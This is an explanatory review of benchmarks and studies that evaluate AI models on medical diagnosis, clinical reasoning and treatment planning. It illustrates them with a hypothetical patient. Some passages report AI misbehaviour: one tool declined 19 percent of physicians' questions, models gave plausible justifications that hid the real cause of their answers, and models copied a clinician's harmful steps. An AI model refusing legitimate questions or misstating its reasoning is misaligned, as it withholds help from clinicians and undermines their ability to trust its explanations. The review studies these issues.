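| Standard | The patient's final diagnosis | The manual's list of plausible conditions |
| Models | o1, a reasoning model, and GPT-4o | 21 models, optional reasoning settings off |
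| Graders | Two blinded attending physicians | One medical student per response |
| Physicians for comparison | Two | None |

The success rule probably explains most of the disagreement. Suppose the manual's key for Mrs. Doyle had the four conditions on list A plus pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. List A would fail for leaving out pericarditis, even though it puts the right diagnosis first. The same list would get the highest possible score in the emergency study.

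Newer models also do badly when they have to match a whole set of diagnoses. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models the information available when emergency patients were admitted and compared their answers with the diagnoses recorded for the emergency visit. Without extra training, every general and medical model tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, matched the full set in fewer than 4 percent of visits. A far smaller model that the researchers had trained on the same hospital's records matched the full set in 32 to 36 percent. This model did use the evidence, since its results fell sharply when the evidence was removed, but it had probably also learned how many diagnoses the hospital tends to record.

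Rao and colleagues explain the low scores differently, arguing that models settle on a single answer too early while physicians keep several possibilities open. That may be true of some models, but a failure rate can't establish it, because selecting too many options counts as a failure just as selecting too few does.

The studies' results on early diagnosis agree more than their conclusions suggest. Rao and colleagues found that models were weakest at the start of a case, and o1 was also less accurate at triage than at admission. Buckley and colleagues found the same pattern when they revealed 377 CPC cases one event at a time. OpenAI's o3 listed the correct diagnosis in 27 percent of cases after the first event, and its accuracy rose by 28 percentage points by the fifth. But the two physicians in the emergency study were also less accurate at triage than at admission, by a wider margin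 than o1. Rao and colleagues had no physician comparison, so they can show that early differentials are hard for models, but not that physicians do better. They say their study wasn't designed to answer that question.

The *Science* result is therefore the better evidence on whether a model's short list is likely to contain the patient's diagnosis. PrIME-LLM shows that models rarely reproduce an expert's complete list, though it is unclear how often a second expert would.

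### Dangerous conditions

A list can contain the right diagnosis and still be unsafe if it omits a dangerous alternative. If Mrs. Doyle had turned out to have pneumonia, a list containing only "pneumonia" would have perfect top-1 accuracy and a Bond score of 5, but any physician who sent her home without considering a clot would have taken a serious risk.

Brodeur and colleagues separately tested whether o1-preview would include the diagnoses that nobody should miss, using 18 teaching cases for which physicians had already listed them. Given only the triage information, the model included a median of 92 percent of these diagnoses, not significantly more than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. In the worst quarter of cases, it left out more than a third. The same model had outscored physicians on most of the paper's other tests, including those of written reasoning and treatment decisions,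 so a high score for finding the correct diagnosis does not guarantee that a model will also list the dangerous ones.

Some scoring rules penalize a list more heavily for omitting a dangerous diagnosis. In *ClinDEF* (2025), a list can earn up to 10 points but gets 0 if it leaves out the most dangerous explanation for the symptoms, such as bleeding around the brain in someone with a headache. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its lowest mark for missing a dangerous condition that the evidence already pointed to. Without the requirement about evidence, a model could protect its score by listing every lethal disease for every patient.

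### The cost of a long list

Each extra suggestion takes time to consider and may lead to a test. If her physician took list C seriously, Mrs. Doyle might have an ultrasound for gallstones and another scan for a torn artery. Scans also reveal things nobody was looking for, such as the nodule in her lung. That finding may prove valuable, but many others lead only to worry and more tests.

Older diagnostic software often suggested inappropriate diagnoses. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* cites a comparison of four programs in which experts considered only 21 to 46 percent of the suggestions appropriate. In *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, doctors rated whole lists from poor to excellent, and a list could be rated poor for omitting the most important conditions or for including unrelated diseases.

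Limiting the list to five diagnoses, as in the emergency study, prevents the worst padding but counts each diagnosis equally. A rare, deadly condition may be worth listing if a quick blood test can rule it out, while a common, harmless one may not be if checking for it requires a biopsy. Neither top-k accuracy nor the Bond score accounts for how serious a condition is or how hard it is to test for. To measure whether a diagnosis was worth listing, researchers would have to record which tests physicians order after reading the list and what those tests find.

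### Diagnoses that nobody confirms

Many patients leave the emergency department without a definite diagnosis. *Diagnostic Performance, Triage Safety, and Usability of a Clinical Decision Support System* excluded 35 of 248 patients (14 percent) from its accuracy figures because their records had no usable diagnosis. CPC cases exclude such patients by design, since each case needs a known answer. Published accuracy therefore describes patients with an identified illness, and a model's performance on the others remains largely unknown.

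When a patient has no confirmed diagnosis, researchers can score a system against experts' best guess, but this measures agreement with the experts rather than accuracy. Buckley and colleagues tested their system, Dr. CaBot, on referral letters for 72 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US program for people whose illness doctors have failed to explain. Of these patients, 26 eventually received an established diagnosis. For the other 46, the researchers used the diagnosis that experts had suggested after reviewing the records. CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 72 percent of the patients with a suggested diagnosis and 50 percent of those with an established one. The difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that the system and the experts tend to give the same plausible answers, some of them wrong. The paper's headline figure of 69 percent combines both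 groups and counts an answer as correct if it names the right broad category of disease.

Using hospital billing records avoids the need for experts, but the records don't list conditions that physicians considered and ruled out. A heart attack belonged on Mrs. Doyle's list until her troponin came back normal, yet it would not appear among her recorded diagnoses. If list A were scored against those diagnoses, three of its four entries would count as false positives.

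The recorded diagnoses may also depend on information that arrived too late for the model being tested to use. In *EarlyDx*, a language model compared 242,729 recorded diagnoses with what was known at admission. It found direct support for 33 percent, indirect support for 37 percent and none for 30 percent. Li and colleagues therefore base their main score on the directly supported diagnoses. Even among these, models without extra training found 37 to 65 percent of those that appeared word for word in the record but only 3 to 31 percent of those they had to infer.

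*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* recommends judging a differential by the evidence available at the time, even if it didn't rank the eventual diagnosis first. That is fairer to physicians and models, since the most reasonable first guess is sometimes wrong. But the score would then depend on a panel's opinion of what was reasonable instead of on the patient's eventual diagnosis, so agreement among the graders would matter even more.

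## Scoring the reasoning and the treatment plan

A model can name the right diagnosis for a bad reason, and a right diagnosis can still lead to a bad decision. Mrs. Doyle's knee operation and swollen calf are sound reasons to rank pulmonary embolism first. If a model ranks it first because of her slightly raised temperature, its list gets the same Bond score, but the same reasoning would lead to errors with other feverish patients. Even with the right diagnosis, a plan that recommends apixaban without stopping her ibuprofen is dangerous.

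### The R-IDEA scale

The Revised-IDEA scale (R-IDEA) grades the reasoning that a clinician writes down, from 0 to 10 points. Medical educators developed it to give trainee doctors feedback on their admission notes. It has four parts, which *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* lists:

| Part | Points | What Mrs. Doyle's physician might write |
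|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | A 67-year-old woman, three weeks after a knee replacement, has new breathlessness, chest pain on breathing in, low oxygen and a swollen calf |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | Pulmonary embolism, then pneumonia, heart attack and heart failure |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | Recent surgery and a swollen calf both suggest a clot |
| Explanation of the alternatives | 0–2 | Pneumonia would explain the temperature and pain but not the calf |

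According to ICE Blog's *#KeyLIMEPodcast 355*, 53 percent of the trainees' notes in the original study scored 6 or more, which counts as high quality. A note that gets no points for the summary can still reach 6 with full marks on the rest.

Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on 20 cases from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patients for teaching clinical reasoning. Each case has four stages (triage, questions about symptoms, physical examination and test results), which gives 80 responses. The model got a perfect score on 78 of them. In an earlier study of the same cases, GPT-4 had perfect scores on 47 of 80, attending physicians on 28 of 80 and residents on 16 of 72. Differences in grading between the two studies may explain part of the gap, though hardly all of it. o1-preview's scores are also so close to the maximum that the scale can barely show whether a newer model is better.

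#### Reasoning or fluent writing

R-IDEA probably measures more than style. To get full marks, a writer must identify the relevant findings and connect them to the right diagnoses, and a reader can check those connections. GPT-4 writes as fluently as o1-preview but got far fewer perfect scores, so fluency alone isn't enough to get one.

However, the scale can only grade what is written. An attending physician may know exactly why a heart attack is unlikely and not bother to write it down, while a model can easily add another paragraph. The researchers also asked o1-preview for a summary of the problem, a ranked differential and a justification, which are nearly the same items the scale grades.

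On the same cases, o1-preview had no clear lead in listing the dangerous diagnoses that should not be missed, although 18 cases are too few to rule out a moderate gain. If R-IDEA measured diagnostic reasoning in general, we would expect near-perfect scores to come with fewer of these diagnoses missed. The Healer result is strong evidence that o1-preview explains its diagnoses more completely than physicians do, but much weaker evidence that it reasons better.

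### Updating a probability after a test

Good reasoning also means changing the estimated probability of a disease by the right amount after a test result. That amount depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, which is the share of people without the disease who test negative.

Suppose that 40 percent of patients like Mrs. Doyle have a pulmonary embolism, and that a CT scan has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. Of 1,000 such patients:

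- 400 have an embolism. The scan finds 360 of them and misses 40.
- 600 do not. The scan is negative in 570 and falsely positive in 30.

After a positive scan, the probability of an embolism is 360 / (360 + 30), or 92 percent. After a negative scan, it is 40 / (40 + 570), or about 7 percent. In a group of 1,000 patients where only 1 percent have an embolism, the same scan would produce 9 true positives and about 50 false ones, so a positive result would raise the probability to only 15 percent. Anyone who ignored the low starting probability would badly overestimate the chance of an embolism after a positive scan.

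Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview five questions of this kind, 100 times each. They compared its estimates with GPT-4's and with those of 553 practitioners (290 residents, 202 attending physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants) from earlier studies. An expert panel had set the reference ranges from published research. The table gives median estimates for four of the cases, in percent, before and after a positive test.

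| Condition | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42, then 46–65 | 70, then 95 | 72, then 95 | 80, then 95 |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3, then 3–9 | 0.3, then 2.8 | 1.4, then 7.8 | 5, then 50 |
| Cardiac ischemia | 1–4.4, then 2–11 | 5, then 10.9 | 2.5, then 68.7 | 10, then 70 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1, then 0–8.3 | 15, then 90 | 25.6, then 90 | 20, then 80 |

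The models did better than the practitioners overall, and o1-preview's estimates were close to the reference for breast cancer and ischemia. But both models and the practitioners greatly overestimated the probability of pneumonia and urinary infection, and after a positive urine test, the practitioners' median estimate was slightly closer to the reference than either model's.

An estimate can be wrong because it started from the wrong probability or because the test result was given the wrong weight. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). In the CT example this is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, which turns odds of 2 to 3 into 12 to 1. For breast cancer, the practitioners' medians imply a factor of 19, and the reference ranges imply about 15 to 33. Their update was therefore reasonable, but their starting estimate was about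 20 times too high. On ischemia, GPT-4 started within the reference range but then multiplied the odds by about 86, when the ranges imply a factor of 2 or 3. These factors are rough because they come from group medians.

The practitioners' estimates also varied much more than the models'. That is unsurprising, since 553 people with different training will differ more than 100 runs of one model.

### Script concordance testing

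Most clinical findings have no well-established sensitivity and specificity, so script concordance testing uses experts' judgment instead. Each question gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new fact, and the test-taker rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

Suppose Mrs. Doyle's physician is considering pneumonia and learns that her chest X-ray is clear. Of ten experts, six choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0. Under the usual scoring rule, an answer's score is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Here −1 scores 1 point, −2 scores 0.5, 0 scores 0.17 and any positive answer scores nothing. The scores depend heavily on who the experts are, and the guide by AMEE, an association for medical educators, stresses choosing the panel carefully.

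In the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), McCoy, Swamy and colleagues collected 750 such questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. GPT-4o scored highest among the models, at 63.6 percent, while o1-preview scored 58.5 percent despite its strong results on R-IDEA. The models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

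The journal version covered ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 67.8 percent, while DeepSeek R1 got 55.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1 percent. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and tended not to recognize when a new fact should change nothing. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step may make it less flexible. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 is also trained this way and scored highest. The scoring also depends on how strong an answer is, so a model that learned to answer −1 instead of −2 could gain points on questions like the X-ray one without understanding X-rays any better.

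### ER-Reason

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to real emergency records instead of separate teaching questions. Each of its 194 cases has three to five possible diagnoses and presents the evidence in steps. At each step, the model rates how the new evidence affects a diagnosis and reranks the whole list. Two emergency physicians rated every step independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

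Extended reasoning did not help. GPT-5.2 agreed with the physicians' ratings equally well with and without its "thinking" mode (weighted kappa 0.68), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses slightly worse with thinking. The physicians gave exactly the same rating as each other only 53 percent of the time. On the final ranking, however, the correlation between the two physicians was 0.77, while the best model's correlation with the consensus was 0.63. A consensus is easier to match than one physician's opinion, so these models probably did fall short of the physicians' level of agreement.

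Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models lack skill in updating their diagnoses rather than medical knowledge, but this is uncertain. When a physician's explanation of the latest evidence was added to the prompt, GPT-5.2 Thinking ranked the correct diagnosis first in 86 percent of cases, up from 70 percent. But some explanations nearly gave away the answer, and one called pulmonary embolism the least likely diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations may have worked partly by directing attention to the right condition.

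They also suggest that early mistakes carry forward and worsen later rankings. Their own comparison gives some reason for doubt, since seven of the eight models found the final diagnosis more often when the evidence came in steps than when it came all at once. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so this isn't conclusive.

### Does the displayed reasoning produce the answer?

In one ER-Reason case, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the correct diagnosis although some of its intermediate steps were wrong. We can't tell from the text alone whether the model recovered from its mistakes or the steps it displayed had little influence on its answer.

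Experiments outside medicine have shown that models can misstate the reasons for their answers. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) cites the best-known example, *Language models don't always say what they think*. In one experiment, the researchers ordered the options in a prompt's sample questions so that the correct answer always came first. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions and justified it with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern.

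In ER-Reason, whenever GPT-5.2 rated a diagnosis as more or less likely, its ranking of that diagnosis moved the same way. For Claude 4.5 Thinking, this happened 87 percent of the time. High consistency between explanation and answer is desirable, but a model can also achieve it by writing an explanation to fit an answer it would have given anyway.

Reasoning text can influence an answer, as the physicians' explanations did, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a model's own text did so in a particular case. If a model attributes its diagnosis to Mrs. Doyle's swollen calf, a researcher can delete the swelling from her record and run the case again. If the rest of the answer stays the same, including the model's confidence, the swelling was probably not the reason. Without such a test, we can't assume that the displayed reasoning caused the answer. It is still useful to a physician,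 who can check each stated fact against the record and each inference against medical knowledge.

### A points rubric for treatment decisions

A case usually has one final diagnosis but may have several acceptable plans. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2-centimeter lung nodule found by chance in a hospital patient. The best next step might be an immediate biopsy for someone unlikely to return, a PET scan for someone reluctant to have a biopsy, or repeated scans for someone with a short life expectancy.

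To score such decisions, the researchers wrote five cases and convened a panel for each, with one member of the research team, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field. Each panel revised its list of acceptable answers over several rounds, a procedure known as a modified Delphi process. The researchers then tried the lists on pilot groups and refined them. Test-takers earn points for every answer the panel considered reasonable and generally lose no points for wrong ones. A score of 40 percent is therefore not a failing grade.

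On these cases, o1-preview scored a median of 89 percent, compared with 42 percent for GPT-4 and 34 percent for physicians using ordinary resources in Goh and colleagues' trial. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that o1-preview scored 41 points higher than GPT-4 (95 percent confidence interval 29 to 53).

o1-preview's lead is large, but it was measured on only five clinical problems. The model answered each problem three times, and repeated answers to the same five problems are weak evidence of how it would do on others. The panels also chose the problems to cover general medicine, not to match how often physicians see them. A model that does well on unexplained weight loss and antibiotic choices may do worse on heart failure or pregnancy.

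#### Points for a long list

In a letter to *Science*, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that the rubric rewards listing. One question about weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items, with no deduction for unnecessary tests, and an abdominal CT scan earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. In a separate experiment on choosing tests, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests for a patient with Crohn's disease, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful."

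The objection is a good reason to distrust o1-preview's lead over the physicians, who had an hour for up to five cases. It applies less to o1-preview's lead over GPT-4, which also tends to write long answers but scored only 42 percent. To separate judgment from thoroughness, researchers could limit models and physicians to the same number of recommendations or deduct points for bad ones.

### NOHARM: harm from bad advice and from missing advice

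*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025, revised 2026) is a benchmark that deducts points for bad recommendations. Its 100 cases span ten specialties and are based on questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect patients' identities. Eight language models generated possible actions for each case. Physicians merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9.

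A rating of 7 or more means that the physician should take the action, so leaving it out is a harm of omission. A rating of 3 or less means that the action would do more harm than good, so recommending it is a harm of commission. Ratings of 1 and 9, the ends of the scale, mark severe harm, but an error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed. In Mrs. Doyle's case, "start apixaban" might get a 9 and "continue ibuprofen" a 1, so a plan could make a severe error by leaving out the first or including the second.

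The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent across 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors.

Wu and colleagues also scored a plan to do nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases. A benchmark that counted only harmful advice would have given that plan a perfect safety score. The worst model's plans carried only about a third less risk of severe harm than doing nothing.

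These percentages don't measure how often patients would be harmed. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the model implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a physician reading the advice might add without prompting. The method could also be too lenient, because language models proposed the actions. If none of the eight proposed a step, it might be missing from the rubric, and no model would lose points for omitting it.

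Length seems to matter less here than in the five management cases. When Wu and colleagues penalized long answers, the models' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation above 0.99). Irrelevant details had a larger effect. Specialists chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the recommendations, such as an extra item of medical history, and every model did worse on the altered versions.

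A plan can also go wrong because of what a clinician tells the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that 21 models, when given a clinician's flawed reasoning, sometimes copied its harmful next steps. Keeping only the steps that a model recommended in most of its repeated runs reduced the copying of harmful steps. For 10 of the models, it removed every copied step that could have killed the patient.

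### Do physicians weigh treatment options better?

Andrew Parsons, a physician who studies how doctors make treatment decisions, argues in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026) that diagnosis largely involves matching a patient to a familiar pattern, which suits language models, while treatment means setting priorities under uncertainty, often with no single right answer.

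The published scores don't support his conclusion. On the five management cases, o1-preview scored far above physicians, and in NOHARM many systems did better than generalist physicians, even those who had a model's help. His argument is stronger on what these tests leave out. Mrs. Doyle's physician can ask whether she can afford apixaban, notice that she is frightened of bleeding, and change the plan when she hesitates. A written case fixes these details in advance, so it can't show whether a physician or a model would handle them better.

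One NOHARM case comes close to this kind of decision. A woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave weight to her wishes and proposed a slower infusion with protective drugs. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Wu and colleagues present this as the stronger answer. The rubric could establish how dangerous another infusion would be, but not how much risk she would accept for a chance to control the cancer.

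## Which cases a model is tested on

The NOHARM cases are based on questions that physicians sent to specialists. Most tests of medical models use more easily obtained material, such as exam questions or journal cases. A high score on that material predicts results for other patients only to the extent that the material resembles their cases, and less so if the model saw the answers in training.

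### Licensing-exam questions

MedQA, the best-known exam benchmark, takes its multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Most describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis or the next step. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on MedQA's 1,273 test questions. The two best, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, each got 94.7 percent, compared with 86.1 percent for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87 percent for human experts. The pass mark is about 60 percent. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6 and 97.2 percent on Japan's national medical exam.

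Scores this high barely separate good models. Nananukul and Kejriwal pooled MedQA with three other question sets, for a total of 3,076 questions. All twelve of their main models answered the same 47 percent of the questions correctly, and all twelve missed the same 107. On 94 of those 107, at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked the answer keys and judged the keyed answer to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous on 65 of the 107. No clinician has confirmed those judgments, but the last few points on an exam may well depend on mistakes in the key.

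### Replacing the correct option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models work out exam answers or recognize them. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers." They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Six models answered both versions of each question, with instructions to reason step by step.

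| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The three middle rows are uncertain because the article's table gives the drops above, but its text gives drops of 33.8 points for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o. The published confidence intervals are also doubtful, since all their limits are multiples of 1/74, as if they came from 74 questions instead of 68.

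Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a model that really reasons should do equally well on both. The drops in score show that these models relied on seeing the correct option. They are weaker evidence of pattern matching, because the altered questions may be harder. Suppose the correct answer for Mrs. Doyle's next test was a CT scan of her lung arteries, and "none of the other answers" has replaced it. If an ultrasound of her leg veins is still on the list, a good physician might choose it, since a clot there would justify the same treatment. The clinician's check should have removed the worst such cases, but no physicians took the altered test, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen.

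Models may also avoid "none of the above" because they have learned that it is rarely correct, which is a test-taking habit rather than a gap in medical knowledge. Researchers could measure this habit by replacing a wrong option with the same phrase and counting how often models choose it. A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model is reasoning either, because a model that remembered the original answer could notice that it was missing. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. All six models date from early 2025 or earlier.

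### Withholding the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from 2,576 multiple-choice questions. The average score of the twelve models they tested fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent, and every model lost at least 24 points. Two models with extra medical training, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most. The lead of large models over small ones from the same company grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers could underestimate this gap if it relies on multiple-choice exam scores.

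Physicians in the emergency department don't choose from four options, so the open version is closer to real work, and the 82.3 percent on the multiple-choice version overstates what the models could produce unaided. But the 50.9 percent on the open version understates what they know, because some of the drop comes from questions that don't suit the open format. One asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar, which nobody could answer without seeing the statements. Others probably have several acceptable answers, while the key contains only one.

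### Tests for memorization

A model has memorized a test case if it can reproduce the case or its answer from its training text. Models may have memorized exam questions and journal cases because copies circulate online. *AI Consilium* (2026) used cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and also gave its models each case's title and digital identifier. Its authors acknowledge that they cannot separate memory from reasoning.

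The simplest test for memorization gives a model the first part of a text and compares its continuation with the original. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) notes that a close match is strong evidence of memorization, but that a model can fail to match a text it has seen. Stock phrases can also produce a false match, so when Li and colleagues had models complete radiology reports from the public database behind EarlyDx, they compared each continuation with both the real report and an unrelated one. They could not rule out that the proprietary models had seen the data. But memorization should have helped the models name diagnoses that the record only implied, and the models missed those most often.

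Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the four answer options and asked them to write the question. The best model produced a recognizable version of 26.8 percent of the questions. Models averaged 88.4 percent on the questions they could rebuild and 81.0 percent on the rest. Leaving out every rebuilt question would lower the average exam score by 1.3 points. This small drop is reassuring, but a model might remember an answer without being able to rebuild the question, or guess a question from distinctive options without having seen it.

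A model can memorize patients' records without getting better at handling new cases. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) followed a model during extra training on clinical records. After the best point in training, the share of the text it had memorized rose from 7.5 to 11.6 percent, while its accuracy on new patients fell.

### Cases from after the training cutoff

A model cannot have memorized a case published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Brodeur and colleagues therefore compared o1-preview's results on CPC cases published before and after its cutoff. The model's list of diagnoses included the correct one in 79.8 percent of the earlier cases and 73.5 percent of the later ones. The P value was 0.59, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

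This is weak evidence against an effect of memory because there were few later cases. The percentages imply 87 successes in 109 earlier cases and 25 in 34 later ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap in success rates runs from about 10 points in favor of the later cases to 23 points in favor of the earlier ones. If memory had added 15 points, a study of this size would have found a significant difference less than half the time. The later cases might also have been easier, which would hide an effect of memory. Testing physicians, or a model with a much earlier cutoff, on both groups would show whether one group was harder.

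*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* made a similar comparison, testing 21 versions of eight models on 61 journal cases from 2024 to 2026. It found that the models did not consistently do better on cases from before the cutoff. This adds some support, but less than 21 separate tests would, because all the versions answered the same 61 cases.

A model cannot have memorized cases that were never published. Brodeur and colleagues used six such cases, which earlier researchers had kept private for this reason. The median score was 97 percent for o1-preview and 74 percent for physicians with ordinary resources, but six cases are too few to settle the comparison. After adjusting for differences between cases and physicians, the model's estimated lead was 20 points, with a confidence interval from just below 0 to 41.

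### Vignettes, puzzles, records and questions

A test case may not resemble the patients a model will be used for, even if the model has never seen that case. The main kinds of test case differ in who chose the facts they include and which patients they represent.

| Kind of case | Who chose the facts | Patients it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette or exam question | A teacher or examiner | Clear examples of an illness |
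| Published puzzle, such as a CPC case | An editor who knows the diagnosis | People with rare or confusing illnesses |
| Sampled hospital record | Clinicians, during care | People treated at that hospital |
| Clinician's own question | The clinician who asks | People whose care raised a question for that tool |

A vignette about Mrs. Doyle would mention her knee operation and swollen calf in the first two sentences. In her record, the operation might be in an old surgical note and the swelling in a nurse's entry, among dozens of irrelevant details. Whoever wrote the vignette has already done part of the diagnosis by picking out the relevant facts. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that such cleaned-up cases may overstate how well models would do with messier data. Tests that release a record step by step remove some of this help.

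Vignettes remain useful where records are scarce or represent the wrong population. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases written in Kenya. Testing a model on a random sample of Boston emergency patients would not show whether it suits a clinic with different diseases and fewer scanners.

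Few studies used real patient data before large benchmarks of clinical text such as EarlyDx and BRIDGE appeared. A 2024 review in *JAMA*, *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, found that only about 5 percent had done so.

### BRIDGE

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from 59 collections of clinical text in nine languages. The tasks include finding symptoms in a note, predicting a diagnosis, assigning billing codes and summarizing a record. Hospital notes or published case reports are used in 68 of them, and online consultations between patients and doctors in the other 19. Mass General Brigham announced the journal version, in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, in *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*.

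The highest overall BRIDGE score without examples was 44.8 out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) contrasts this with exam scores of about 92. The two numbers are not comparable, because an exam score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, while the BRIDGE score averages whatever measure each task uses. On some of these measures, such as ROUGE-L, even good work scores far below 100.

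When the prompt included five worked examples, 91 of the 95 models improved, and the best score rose to 55.5. The examples show the expected labels and format, so part of the original shortfall probably came from unfamiliar conventions rather than from misunderstanding the notes. The results for individual languages also need caution, because English has 35 tasks while French, Norwegian and Portuguese have three each.

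Models can score well on real clinical text. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, asked 1,664 factual questions about the records of 183 patients who had breast cancer screening or treatment. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 95.3 percent correctly, although 2.9 percent of its answers contained a clinically significant error. Finding a stated fact in a long record is easier than most medical tasks. Models were much less reliable when asked whether the patient had drug treatment before surgery, with accuracy ranging from 4.7 to 98.7 percent depending on the model.

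### General models and specialized clinical tools

Many physicians use tools built for medicine, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, to look up answers to clinical questions. Researchers at NYU Langone compared these two tools with general models in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, and Dennstädt reports the results in the heise article *Medicine*. The study's third test used 100 questions that doctors had typed into the hospital's own version of GPT, and blinded physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4.

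| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (0–100) | Doctors' questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models led on all three tests, but the physicians' ratings showed no significant difference in safety. UpToDate's average depends on how reviewers scored refusals, because it declined to answer 19 percent of the doctors' questions. If reviewers gave every refusal the lowest score, its other answers would have averaged about 3.7, the same as the general models. Reviewers probably gave refusals some credit for safety, so the actual average for its other answers is likely lower.

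*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that both companies objected. OpenEvidence argued that general models had trained on the public benchmarks. It also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, and the researchers replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests. UpToDate criticized the small set of doctors' questions, which the researchers have not released in full. The objection about training data is reasonable for MedQA and HealthBench but doesn't explain the result on the doctors' questions.

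A second study that month had the opposite result. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. Physicians in the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side, without knowing which system wrote them, and chose the better one. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 18 to 31). Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's share of losses exceeded its share of wins by 21 points.

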